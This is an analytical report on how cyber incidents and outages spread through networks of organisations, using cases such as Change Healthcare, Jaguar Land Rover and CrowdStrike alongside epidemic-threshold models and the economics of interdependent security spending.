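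Providers could switch to another intermediary, but that meant new connections and paperwork while thousands of others were trying to do the same. Advance payments worked faster. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, advanced about $3.3 billion to hospitals, doctors and other suppliers. By June 2024 it had recovered more than 96% of the money, which suggests that most recipients' cash shortages were temporary. Change Healthcare itself paid out more than $3 billion to providers, according to SC Media's *Jaguar Land Rover ransomware attack had $2.8B economic impact in UK*.

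The repaid advances understate the loss because they leave out interest on other borrowing, staff time spent on paper claims, and any practice that closed or was sold before help arrived.

### Jaguar Land Rover: a large customer stops buying

The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) spread losses in the other direction, from a large firm to its smaller suppliers. JLR halted production at its UK factories for about five weeks from 1 September. Its suppliers' machines still worked, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* reports that demand for their components plummeted.

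Suppliers were also waiting to be paid. On 25 September, Jaguar Land Rover said it had restored enough invoicing capacity to start clearing a backlog of payments to them (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). A supplier could therefore have lost new orders and gone without payment for old ones in the same month. The car industry's trade body called an extraordinary meeting of parts makers on 19 September, which government officials attended (SystemTek, *Joint statement on UK government-industry supplier meeting regarding Jaguar Land Rover*, 2025).

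The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations (Computer Weekly, *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). The likely range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The centre placed the attack in the third of its five categories, which covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion (NFDA, *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact*, 2025).

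The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reported that JLR bears more than half of the cost. The other 5,000 organisations therefore lost less than £950 million between them, or under £190,000 each on average. Individual losses varied widely, because the group includes both dealers with cars in stock and factories that make one part for one customer.

The centre estimated these costs using a model in October 2025, before JLR had fully recovered. National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers* also cites analysts whose estimate was much lower, at around £50 million a week, which would come to £250 million over five weeks. The centre's estimate may be higher partly because it included supply chain losses and the cost of rebuilding IT systems, and because the centre did not expect full recovery until January 2026.

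On the centre's figures, the losses outside JLR were smaller than JLR's own, whereas customers of the firms NotPetya infected apparently lost four times as much as the firms themselves. The two ratios are not really comparable, because the JLR figures cover costs within the UK and the NotPetya ratio covers the profits of large customers around the world.

JLR's suppliers suffered badly, but Crosignani and colleagues found no clear effect on suppliers after NotPetya. Differences between the suppliers help explain why. Maersk and Merck buy from many large companies that could sell to someone else or wait a few weeks. A small factory with tools for a particular Land Rover part cannot sell that part to Toyota, and it would probably not appear in the study's database of mostly listed firms.

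The British government responded by guaranteeing most of a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, according to teiss. One aim was to support suppliers, but the loan went to JLR. It could help suppliers if JLR used it to pay them sooner, though it did not replace the orders they had lost.

### What makes an outage systemic

The credit union outage affected 60 institutions but did not threaten the payment system. Stopping any one of Fedwire's five largest senders could have, because so much money passes through each of them. Change Healthcare was dangerous because so many clinics depended on it and could not switch quickly. Concentration and the lack of substitutes both matter, so a large supplier that customers can replace within a day is a much smaller threat.

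The harm from an outage grows faster than its length. In the 2021 draft of the pre-mortem, the cash that other banks needed to return to their thresholds rose from $122 billion after one day to about $1 trillion after five, roughly eight times as much. With payments from 2020, Eisenbach and colleagues found a rise from $160 billion to $1.5 trillion. Both simulations assume that banks keep paying as usual and that no central bank steps in, and these assumptions become less realistic with each day.

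A couple of extra weeks of stoppage can leave a small firm without cash. Suppose a parts maker has £150,000 in the bank and spends £60,000 a week on wages, rent and loan repayments. Its main customer stops buying, and its other customers bring in £20,000 a week after paying for materials. The firm loses £40,000 a week and runs out of money in just under four weeks. It would survive a three-week stoppage but not a five-week one, unless it could borrow or cut its costs.

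Suppose that £100,000 of the £150,000 was a payment due from the main customer, whose invoicing has failed. The firm then has only £50,000, which lasts about nine days. A credit line of £100,000 would let it last as long as before. The affected customers in the NotPetya study had this kind of protection, but many small suppliers do not.

If enough such firms close, a temporary outage can do lasting damage. The car maker may restart after five weeks and find that the only company making one of its brackets has closed. Its other suppliers then lose orders again, even though the computers are working.

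Cash reserves can run low across a whole system too. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that an attack on a top-five bank would have done about 50% more damage in late February or early March 2020, as the pandemic unsettled markets, than in the rest of that year. The risk began to fall in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve supplied banks with large amounts of cash.

Emergency money works well when a shortage of money is the problem, as it was for the banks and for clinics that relied on Change Healthcare. It is much less useful to a hospital waiting for blood test results or a government waiting for vaccines.

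## What network models say about where contagion starts and stops

The losses from NotPetya reached the infected companies' customers and then faded. How far trouble spreads depends partly on the pattern of connections around the organisation where it starts. Researchers study this pattern with network models, which represent each organisation as a node and each connection as a link.

Links often have a direction. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) draws a link from node A to node B when A's security affects B's. A provider that sends updates to a hospital therefore has a link to the hospital. There is also a link back if malware on the hospital's computers can infect the computer of a provider's technician who logs in to them. Software components form a similar network. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network*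 (Ogenrwot, 2025) mapped a public collection of Java code as 1.3 million nodes and 20.9 million directed links. A flaw in one component can affect every program that includes it, but a flaw in one of those programs doesn't affect the component.

### When an infection dies out

In the standard epidemic model, an infected node passes the infection along each of its links at a rate β (beta) and recovers at a rate δ (delta), after which it can catch the infection again. For a company, recovery means finding and removing the intruder. Reinfection is realistic if the company restores its servers without fixing the flaw that let the intruder in. The ratio β/δ is roughly the number of times an infected node would pass the infection along one link before recovering.

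In the usual approximation, an infection dies out if

β / δ < 1 / λ

where λ (lambda) is the network's largest eigenvalue. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) credits this threshold to Chakrabarti and colleagues. The eigenvalue measures how quickly the number of possible routes through the network multiplies. Start at any node and count the routes that are one step long, then two steps, then three. In the long run the count grows by about the same factor with each extra step, and that factor is the largest eigenvalue.

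If a provider has 50 customers and links work in both directions, 50 routes lead out from the provider, and each customer's only route leads back to it. The number of routes therefore grows 50-fold every two steps, or by √50 ≈ 7.07 per step, so the threshold is 1/7.07, or about 0.14. In a ring, where each organisation connects only to its two neighbours, the number of routes doubles at every step, so the eigenvalue is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. A ring of 51 organisations has only one more link than the provider's network (51 against 50), but an infection must be about three and a half times as strong to survive in it.

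Suppose an infection spreads along each link at a rate of 0.1 per week, and organisations take two weeks on average to recover (δ = 0.5 per week). The ratio is 0.2, so the infection would die out in the ring but might persist around the provider. To bring the ratio below 0.14, the provider and its customers would need to recover in under ten days on average. Faster clean-up can therefore stop an infection from circulating even if organisations get no better at keeping intruders out.

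The result doesn't depend much on the details of recovery. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) showed that the same eigenvalue sets the threshold in many other epidemic models, including some in which recovered nodes are immune for a while. However, *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) explains that 1/λ is only a lower bound on the true threshold, so an infection below it dies out quickly, but one above it may too. Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi (2016), in *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models*, note that the bound is loose for a hub with separate customers, so the provider's network could probably withstand a ratio somewhat above 0.14.

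The threshold is also a poor measure of the damage from a single attack. If infection can pass only from the provider to its customers, the eigenvalue is zero and no infection can keep circulating, but one breach could still reach all 50 customers. In the Kaseya attack, ransomware passed from MSPs to their customers in this way and stopped there. The threshold is more useful for analyzing malware that spreads by itself than attacks by an intruder using a management console.

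### Why protecting hubs works so well

Simple epidemic models could not explain how computer viruses behaved in the 1990s. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most disappeared within two months, but the survivors typically lasted 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software could usually deal with them within days or weeks. Each survivor also infected only a tiny share of computers. In a model with an ordinary epidemic threshold, viruses could last this long while infecting so few computers only if almost all of them spread just fast enough to persist.

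Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's explanation was that a few computers had far more connections than the rest. If *k* is a node's number of links, the threshold in a randomly connected network is roughly

average of *k* ÷ average of *k*²

Squaring gives the hubs much more weight. If every organisation has 4 links, the threshold is 4/16 = 0.25. If 2% of organisations have 102 links and the other 98% have 2, the average is still 4, but the average of the squares is 212, and the threshold falls to about 0.019.

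In an infinitely large network with enough big hubs, the average of the squares has no limit and the threshold is zero, so even a very weak infection can persist, though it would infect few nodes. In one such network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, an infection with a ratio of 0.05 would settle at about 0.25% of nodes, which fits the old viruses well. Real networks are finite, so their threshold is always above zero, but large enough hubs can make it so low that it offers little protection.

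The same unevenness makes hubs worth protecting. In the network of a provider and 50 customers, perfectly protecting one customer lowers the eigenvalue only from 7.07 to 7. Perfectly protecting the provider instead stops contagion from passing between customers.

In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested this on larger simulated networks at a ratio of 0.25. In a very uneven network, protecting the best-connected 16% of nodes eliminated the infection, while random protection would have to cover every node to do so in a very large network. Where nodes had similar numbers of links, about 38% needed protection, whether hubs were protected first or nodes were chosen at random. On a real map of 6,313 parts of the internet, protecting a random quarter reduced the infected share by less than half.

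Those simulations treat a protected node as impossible to infect, but no amount of spending will make an MSP immune. They also assume that the hubs are known. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) points out that identifying them requires information about the whole network, which is often impractical to collect.

A low-effort alternative is to pick organisations at random, ask each to name one of its connections, and protect the ones they name. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) calls this method very effective, because a random link is likely to lead to a hub. In the invented network where 2% of organisations have 102 links, a randomly picked organisation is a hub 2% of the time, while a connection it names is a hub about half the time. A regulator could similarly ask a sample of clinics who runs their IT and see which names recur, though this would miss suppliers the clinics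 don't know they depend on.

### A provider, 49 small firms and a hospital

Epidemic thresholds describe long-run spread, but a hospital probably cares more about its chance of a breach this year. Suppose its IT provider has a 2% yearly chance of a direct breach. The provider also serves 49 small firms, each with a 20% chance of a breach, and 5% of breaches at those firms spread to the provider. A breach at the provider reaches the hospital 80% of the time.

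Each small firm adds a 1% chance of a breach at the provider (0.20 × 0.05). The provider gets through the year safely only if it avoids a direct breach and nothing spreads up from any of the 49 firms:

- provider's risk: 1 − 0.98 × 0.99⁴⁹ = 1 − 0.98 × 0.611 = about 40%
- hospital's risk: 0.80 × 40% = about 32%

Without the small firms, the hospital's risk would be 1.6%. The table compares four ways of reducing it. The last column repeats the calculation, assuming that only 0.1% of small-firm breaches spread upwards.

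| Change | Hospital's risk if 5% spread up | Hospital's risk if 0.1% spread up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 2.4% |
| Halve each small firm's chance of a breach | 19% | 2.0% |
| Cut upward spread to a tenth (5% to 0.5%, or 0.1% to 0.01%) | 5% | 1.7% |
| Halve the provider's direct risk | just under 32% | 1.6% |
| Halve the chance that a provider breach reaches the hospital | 16% | 1.2% |

When 5% of customer breaches spread up to the provider, halving the provider's direct risk achieves almost nothing, because nearly all of the danger comes through the customers. The provider's total risk is still about 40% (1 − 0.99 × 0.611). Cutting upward spread to 0.5% reduces each firm's contribution from 1% to 0.1%, and the provider's risk falls to about 7% (1 − 0.98 × 0.999⁴⁹). The provider could do much of this itself, for example by having technicians connect to customers from isolated machines.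 Halving the small firms' risk would help the hospital less, and it would require action at 49 separate companies, most with no security staff.

If only 0.1% of customer breaches spread up to the provider, halving the provider's direct risk protects the hospital more than halving the risk at all 49 firms. The two sources of risk contribute equally when about 0.2% of breaches spread up (0.02 ÷ (49 × 0.20)). The ScreenConnect attacks of November 2026 showed that malware can travel from a customer to a technician's machine, but not how often it does. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether spending on small customers' security would do much to protect the hospital.

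The calculation also assumes that the small firms' breaches are independent. If a shared flaw instead let attackers into all 49 firms in one year out of five and into none of them in the other years, each firm would still have a 20% yearly risk. With 5% of breaches still spreading up, the hospital's average risk would fall to 16%, but its risk would be about 74% in the bad year and under 2% in the others. The hospital could therefore learn very little about its risk in a bad year from four quiet ones.

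### When everyone fails at once

On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows machines by sending them a faulty update to Falcon, its software for protecting computers against attacks. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines halted services, and the outage disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget.

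The CrowdStrike update crashed fewer than 1% of Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the size of the disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with organisations that run critical services, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. Organisations that had bought extra protection were therefore more exposed to this failure than those that had not.

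In the CrowdStrike outage, no computer infected another, so an epidemic model of the links between customers would have a transmission rate (β) of zero and predict no outbreak. Adding CrowdStrike to the model as a hub with one-way links would show who was exposed. But the epidemic threshold would still be irrelevant, because all the machines fail in a single step and none passes anything on. The damage from such an outage depends on how many customers install the update before anyone notices the fault, and how long each machine takes to repair. Releasing the update to a few customers first would limit the damage.

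Common-cause failures are easy to underestimate because they may not change the average number of outages. If 1,000 clinics each lose their systems on a random 1% of days, about 10 are down on a typical day, and neighbouring clinics can take their patients. If all 1,000 rely on one component that fails on 1% of days, the average is still 10 a day, but on three or four days a year every clinic is down at once and none can take another's patients.

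CrowdStrike's failure was unusually large but not unique. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) compares it with a 2025 Google Cloud outage, in which a policy update caused errors for users worldwide.

*Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) uses commercial data to link the 100 largest US banks and 100 largest non-bank financial companies to about 200 suppliers that many of them share. Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Microsoft Azure each served at least 95 of the banks. The study ran 50,000 simulations of disasters at such suppliers. When destructive malware hit a cloud provider, it affected from 1 to 90 banks. The banks' combined losses were $0.2 billion or less in half the simulations, but at least $43.5 billion in the worst 0.1%.

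The study's best-known result is that these disasters could cost about 60 times as much as routine incidents. That figure comes from adding together the one-in-a-thousand losses from six scenarios, and a year in which all six happened would be far rarer than one in a thousand. For the costliest single scenario for banks, a data theft at an online shopping platform, the ratio is about 24.

Chang and colleagues also rated about 55% of the shared suppliers as high risk, compared with 27% of the banks. Large suppliers rate worse partly because they are large, since one of the two scores behind the rating rises with a company's size. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the suppliers are weak nodes. The simulations leave out any losses that banks then pass to one another.

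### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this with two networks in which each node depends on one node in the other.

A cascade begins when some power stations fail at random and cut others off from the main grid. In the model, any node cut off from the main part of its network also fails. Computers that relied on the failed stations stop working, which cuts off more computers. The stations that needed those computers then fail, and so on, until the failures stop or almost nothing is left.

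A single random network with an average of 4 links per node keeps a connected main part until 75% of its nodes fail. When two such networks depend on each other, losing about 39% of the nodes in one of them destroys both. Just before that point, about 31% of nodes still work, so an operator might reasonably think the worst was over, but just after it, practically none do. A single network shrinks gradually instead, as *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains.

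Hubs offer less protection in interdependent networks than in a single network, where they usually survive random failures and keep the rest connected. An interdependent hub fails whenever the node it depends on does, and that node may have few connections. Buldyrev and colleagues found that interdependent networks collapsed after fewer failures when connections were spread more unevenly among nodes. A large MSP that relies on one small company for its login system can therefore fail when that company does, even if the MSP's own security is good.

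Real infrastructure is less fragile than a model in which every node depends on another network. A hospital has backup generators, a company may have two internet connections, and a clinic cut off from the main network can still see patients. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also considers partial dependence, in which some nodes can function without the other network.

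The 2003 blackout in North America is a real case of failure crossing between systems. A software bug in an alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, led to a power cut that disrupted communications, water supplies and air traffic, according to *Investigating SCADA Failures in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2014). This supports one step of the model, but it is weaker evidence that failures pass repeatedly back and forth between systems, which is what makes the model's cascades so destructive.

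### Models built on real supply networks

Some countries now have data on which firms buy from which, so researchers can simulate failures on real supply networks. One common measure, the Economic Systemic Risk Index, estimates the economic damage if a particular firm stops operating, as shortages reach its customers and lost orders reach its suppliers. *ESRIcascade.jl* (2026), a paper on faster software for calculating the index, reports that a small core of firms accounts for most of the systemic risk in national supply networks.

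Firms in the core of a supply network tend to depend on one another, so the failure of any one brings down most of the others, and they all have similarly high risk scores. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) found this pattern in food production in two countries. A fairly small firm could therefore be as dangerous as a very large one if it supplies something the large firm cannot replace. The study also found that changing who supplies whom could lower the total risk, but firms cannot see that risk when they choose a supplier.

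Firms that fail at the same time can do much more damage than they would by failing separately. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) used data on Ecuador's firms and found that two firms failing together could do up to 257 times the combined damage of their separate failures. Only 0.14% of pairs did more than four times the combined damage. But a flaw that stopped 100 random firms would involve 4,950 pairs, and at Ecuador's rate about seven of them would exceed that threshold. A common-cause failure is therefore much more likely to include such a pair than two unrelated breakdowns are.

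These models simulate how missing deliveries and lost orders spread between firms, not how intruders move between them. A firm outside the production core could still have administrator access to half the firms in it, and a supply network built from sales data would not show that access.

Models that follow an intruder through suppliers often have to use invented networks. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates a compromise at an AI vendor spreading through 220 banks. Compromises of the most critical vendors caused about eight times the losses of compromises of mid-ranking ones, although the most critical vendors scored only about three times as high for criticality. The vendors, banks and links are all synthetic, and Leytes, who works for a company that sells software to banks, warns against treating any of the numbers as a forecast. The model also makes the strong assumption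 that a compromised vendor can infect any other vendor serving the same bank, even if the two companies have no connection to each other.

### Attackers who choose, links nobody knows about, and defenders who disconnect

Unlike a virus, attackers can choose their targets, and Storm-0940 presumably chose ConnectWise for its reach. Targeting matters most in uneven networks, which withstand random failures well but can fragment if an attacker disables a few hubs. In the hospital example, if attackers targeting the provider raised its direct risk from 2% to 30%, the hospital's risk would rise from 32% to 46%. Halving the provider's direct risk would then lower the hospital's risk to 38%, whereas halving it from 2% made almost no difference.

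Attackers' choices can also produce a pattern of infections that looks like contagion. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) compares firms to people in an epidemic, partly because infections with the ransomware LockBit rose, peaked and fell between May and July 2024. A gang that attacked firms one at a time and then slowed down would produce much the same curve, even if no victim infected another.

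*Systemic Cyber Risk* (Baker and Lee, 2026) presents an index of the risk to the US financial system that takes attackers' choices into account. It uses data on about 5,000 financial institutions and suppliers, and combines the level of attacker activity with each firm's weakness and the system's dependence on that firm. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple were among the suppliers that contributed most to the index. Baker and Lee assume that attackers know roughly what a firm is worth to them but not how much its failure would harm the system. That seems reasonable for criminals seeking a ransom, but not for a government that wants to cause disruption.

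Even a good model of attackers needs an accurate map of dependencies between organizations. According to the New York Fed's account of a 2026 conference, better mapping of these dependencies could have flagged the systemic effects of earlier cyber attacks. The Dallas Fed noted after its own conference that researchers are still trying to identify the channels through which trouble at a supplier spreads. Omitting a link is worse than estimating it inaccurately, because a model with no link between the MSP and the hospital will assign zero risk to that route.

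Most of these models also keep the links fixed while the attack spreads. In practice, people disconnect systems during an attack, as Kaseya's customers did when they switched off their management servers, so the models overestimate how far slow attacks spread. The error is smaller for fast attacks such as the ConnectWise attack, where the burst of sign-ins ended long before the company withdrew the app's access.

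Disconnecting also causes disruption that an epidemic model doesn't include. Suppose the hospital cuts its link in time in half of the provider's breaches. Its yearly risk of a break-in falls from 32% to 16%, but it now has a 20% chance of losing its IT support because it cut the link. The total chance of serious disruption rises slightly, to 36%. Whether the hospital is better off depends on how long it can work without its provider.

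## Why organisations spend too little or too much on shared security

A provider could remove much of a hospital's risk by connecting to its other customers from isolated machines. The provider would pay for the machines and the hospital would get most of the benefit, so the provider will probably buy too few. Underspending of this kind is common, but in some networks organisations spend too much, or the wrong ones spend.

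### Lowest effort, highest effort or the sum

The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways in which separate efforts can combine to protect a group. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems. If two organisations make efforts x₁ and x₂, their joint security F is one of the following:

- weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂)
- best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂)
- total effort: F = x₁ + x₂

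Each organisation chooses its own effort x to maximise

P(F) × v − c × x

where P(F) is the chance that the system keeps working, *v* is what that is worth to the organisation, and *c* is the cost of a unit of effort.

Varian uses city walls as his illustrations. In cyber security, network access is closest to weakest link, because an intruder who can enter through either of two connected organisations will use the easier one. Repairing shared code is closest to best shot, because one good patch serves everyone who uses the code and a second patch for the same flaw adds nothing, although each organisation still has to install the fix. Collective monitoring is closest to total effort, because every organisation that shares what it sees improves the chance that somebody spots an attack. These matches are rough. FireEye's detection of an intruder was enough to expose the whole SolarWinds operation,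 which makes monitoring look more like best shot in that case.

Suppose a failure would cost a hospital $1 million and its supplier $250,000. A unit of effort costs either of them $10,000, and the chance of failure is 1/(1 + F). Acting alone, the hospital would want nine units of effort and the supplier four.

| | Who makes the effort | Chance of failure | Best result for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
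| Weakest link | Both, four units each | 20% | About 13%, with seven units each |
| Total effort | The hospital, nine units | 10% | About 9%, with ten units between them |
| Best shot | Usually the hospital, nine units | 10% | About 9%, with ten units from one of them |

In the weakest-link case, the organisation with less at stake sets the level of effort for both. The hospital gains nothing from a fifth unit unless the supplier matches it. Any equal effort from zero to four units is stable, but Varian considers the highest level the most likely because both organisations prefer it. The hospital has good reason to pay the supplier to do more, because moving from four units each to seven would leave the hospital $45,000 better off and the supplier about $11,000 worse off.

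With total effort, the organisation that gains most relative to its costs does all the work and the other free rides. The hospital may therefore end up doing work that the supplier could do more cheaply. A hospital that commits to its budget first could also spend nothing and leave the supplier to provide its four units of effort. With $1 million at stake, this would leave the hospital slightly worse off, with an expected loss of $200,000 instead of $190,000 in losses and effort. With $800,000 at stake, the hospital would be better off spending nothing, but the chance of failure would be 20% instead of 11%.

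Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, but the two can differ. An organisation that wants a better patch may have to produce a whole new one rather than improve the existing one. Everyone may therefore settle for a mediocre patch from an organisation that had little at stake.

Adding organisations makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one that can do the work cheaply. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include one for which security is very expensive.

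### When a partner's neglect makes protection a bad buy

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with airlines deciding whether to screen bags. An airline could screen the bags its own passengers checked in, but had no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt or London. A company has a similar problem if its defences stop strangers but accept commands from a trusted supplier.

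Take two identical firms. A breach costs $100,000. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct breach, and an unprotected partner brings a 15% chance of contagion. Protection costs $18,000. It prevents direct breaches and stops a firm from infecting its partner, but does nothing against contagion coming the other way. A second breach in the same year adds no further damage. Each firm's expected cost is then:

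| | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | $18,000 | $33,000 |
| Firm does not protect | $20,000 | $32,000 |

The $33,000 is the price of protection plus the expected loss from a 15% chance of losing $100,000. The $32,000 is an expected loss of $20,000 from a 20% chance of a direct breach, plus $12,000 from contagion, which adds to the damage only in the 80% of cases without a direct breach.

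Protection saves a firm $2,000 if its partner also protects, but leaves it $1,000 worse off if the partner doesn't. It is therefore stable for both firms to protect, at a cost of $18,000 each, or for neither to protect, at a cost of $32,000 each. If neither protects, each would save $14,000 if both switched, but neither wants to go first. A subsidy of just over $1,000 to one firm is enough to get both to protect. The subsidised firm protects whatever its partner does, and the partner then protects without a subsidy because doing so reduces its costs from $20,000 to $18,000. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping.

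If *p* is the chance of a direct breach, *q* the chance of contagion, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of protection, there are two stable outcomes when

pL(1 − q) < c < pL

Here that means a narrow range of costs, between $17,000 and $20,000. At $25,000, neither firm would protect even if its partner did, although both would be better off if both protected. Subsidising one firm would therefore not lead the other to protect.

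The trap also depends heavily on the assumptions. If a second breach added further damage, two unprotected firms would each expect to lose $35,000, so either would gain by paying for protection. Either would also gain if protection blocked more than about 7% of contagion. Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012) let protection block some contagion in *Interdependent Defense Games* and consider this reasonable for cyber security. The original assumptions fit best when a breach wipes everything, leaving little for a second one to damage, and arrives through a connection the victim's defences do not check.

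#### Larger groups

A bomb can destroy only one plane, but malware on one computer can infect all the others. Kunreuther and Heal showed that this makes the problem much worse in large computer networks. A firm with *m* unprotected partners gains from protecting itself only if

c < pL × (1 − q)ᵐ

With ten unprotected partners, the limit falls from $17,000 to about $3,900. The first of the eleven firms would need a subsidy of about $14,000. If the firms decide one at a time and do not count on others to follow, nine more would need subsidies, and the total would be about $89,000.

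It would cost much less if the ten firms were connected only to an MSP and not to one another. If a breach can pass along at most one link, a subsidy of about $14,000 to the MSP would be enough, because once the MSP protects itself, its customers face no contagion and will each protect themselves without a subsidy. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) found in *Modeling interdependent risks* that the smallest group whose protection would lead everyone else to protect themselves is also the cheapest group to persuade.

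### When one organisation's protection replaces another's

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a firm has more incentive to protect itself when its partner does. If protection blocks contagion as well as direct breaches, a partner's protection instead reduces that incentive. If the same two firms could buy protection that stops both for $25,000, a firm with an unprotected partner would buy it to avoid an expected loss of $32,000. A firm with a protected partner would not, because its expected loss is only $20,000, so exactly one of the two ends up protecting itself.

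If some organisations neglect security, others may spend too much to make up for it. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) uses this kind of substitution to challenge the common presumption that everyone spends too little.

Their main example is a central organisation connected to four others. In a simplified version, an MSP has four customers and an attack strikes one of the five at random. It spreads through any organisation that lacks protection. A breach costs $100,000 and complete protection costs $30,000. There are two stable outcomes:

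| Who protects | MSP's expected cost | Each customer's expected cost | Total | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the MSP | $30,000 | $20,000 | $110,000 | 0.8 |
| Only the four customers | $20,000 | $30,000 | $140,000 | 0.2 |

When the MSP neglects its security, each customer buys protection that it would not otherwise need. There are then a quarter as many breaches as when the MSP secures itself, but the total cost is $30,000 higher, so counting only breaches would make neglect look better. The MSP also prefers to neglect its security because doing so saves it $10,000.

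The original example from Acemoglu and colleagues contains a numerical error. They say the four outer organisations would choose complete protection, but under their cost function each would do better with about 45%. The simplified version avoids this error and supports the same conclusion.

#### Conditions for underspending

Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out when the usual presumption of too little spending is right for attacks that strike at random. Organisations always spend too little if they all have equivalent positions in the network and choose the same level of protection. For networks in which positions differ, the researchers found two conditions that together guarantee that the number of infections is no lower than would be best for the group.

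One condition is that the network has no loops, or very few near any given organisation. Clusters of similar organisations with sparse links between them also qualify. The other is that protection becomes expensive fast enough as it approaches perfection. If *q* is the chance that an organisation resists an infection that reaches it, and c′(q) is the cost of a little more protection, then

c′(q) × (1 − q)

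must rise with *q*. One cost function that qualifies makes an extra point of protection nine times as expensive at 90% as at 50%. An organisation with careless neighbours will then buy more protection, but never enough to make its overall risk lower than if they had been careful.

The network linking an MSP to its separate customers has no loops, and no real organisation can buy complete protection for a fixed price. These conditions therefore describe this case better than the table's all-or-nothing protection. The more likely result is too many breaches, at least when attacks are random, although some customers may still overspend.

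### When attackers look for an easier target

A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may rob the house next door. Kunreuther and Heal use this example to show that visible protection can harm others, whereas protection by the airlines in their other example helped everyone. The published version of *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) gives one reason organisations may spend too much on security, which is that protection can divert attacks to others.

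The 2013 version includes a pair of connected firms for which the best level of protection is 63%. With the same costs, they would choose about 59% against random attacks, but more than 63% against an attacker who prefers the weaker firm. They overspend only if the attacker can pick a target easily. If picking one is hard, attacks are close to random and the firms underspend again.

The race can be very wasteful when firms are not connected. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) assumes that an attacker sees everyone's defences and attacks one target. Suppose ten firms each have $100,000 to lose, and full protection costs $30,000 per firm. Each firm wants to be slightly safer than the next, so all ten end up fully protected. Together they spend $300,000 to prevent a single loss of $100,000.

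Sharing information changes the result. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) models organisations that pass confidential documents to one another. An attacker who breaks into one organisation gets everything stored there, including its partners' documents. The table applies the paper's formulas to five organisations in equivalent positions, with both cost parameters equal to 1. "Protection" means the chance that an attack on an organisation fails.

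| Organisations whose documents each one holds, including its own (average) | Best protection for the group | Protection chosen against random attacks | Protection chosen if the attacker picks a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 56% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 64% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

When organisations share no documents, each can protect its own by diverting the attacker to another organisation, so they all spend too much. When every organisation holds all the documents, diverting the attacker is useless because the attacker can get the same documents from any of them. Each organisation then spends far too little because it ignores the harm to the other four. A backup company that holds data for thousands of customers is closer to the bottom of the table.

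Cheap AI-driven attacks could weaken diversion. A gang that can afford to attack all ten firms doesn't have to choose between them, so a firm that protects itself no longer diverts the gang to its neighbour. But if the gang has time to negotiate with only a few victims, it may still pick the easiest targets among the firms worth attacking.

#### One defender, a few or many

Lou and colleagues also simulated networks of 64 connected targets, which they divided among one to 64 defenders. When trouble rarely spread between targets, overspending rose with the number of defenders. When trouble spread easily, a moderate number of defenders spent far too little and got the worst results, while 64 defenders with one target each came close to the best result.

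This is surprising, because a few large defenders should pay more attention to how their targets affect one another. But the most important targets often lay on the borders between defenders. A defender with several neighbouring targets also gained little by diverting an attack from one of them, since the attack might hit another of its targets or spread back to it. Defenders with one target each competed to avoid being the weakest, which roughly offset their tendency to ignore harm to others.

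Moving small firms' security to a handful of MSPs might therefore make underspending worse, even though each MSP protects many firms. However, the simulations leave out MSPs' greater expertise, and the pattern also depends on the network. On maps of three real power networks, overspending was the main problem when there were many defenders, even when failures spread fairly easily.

#### How well the evidence supports the models

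These results come from mathematics and simulations, not from data on what organisations spend. Even when Lou and colleagues used real power networks, they simulated the defenders' choices.

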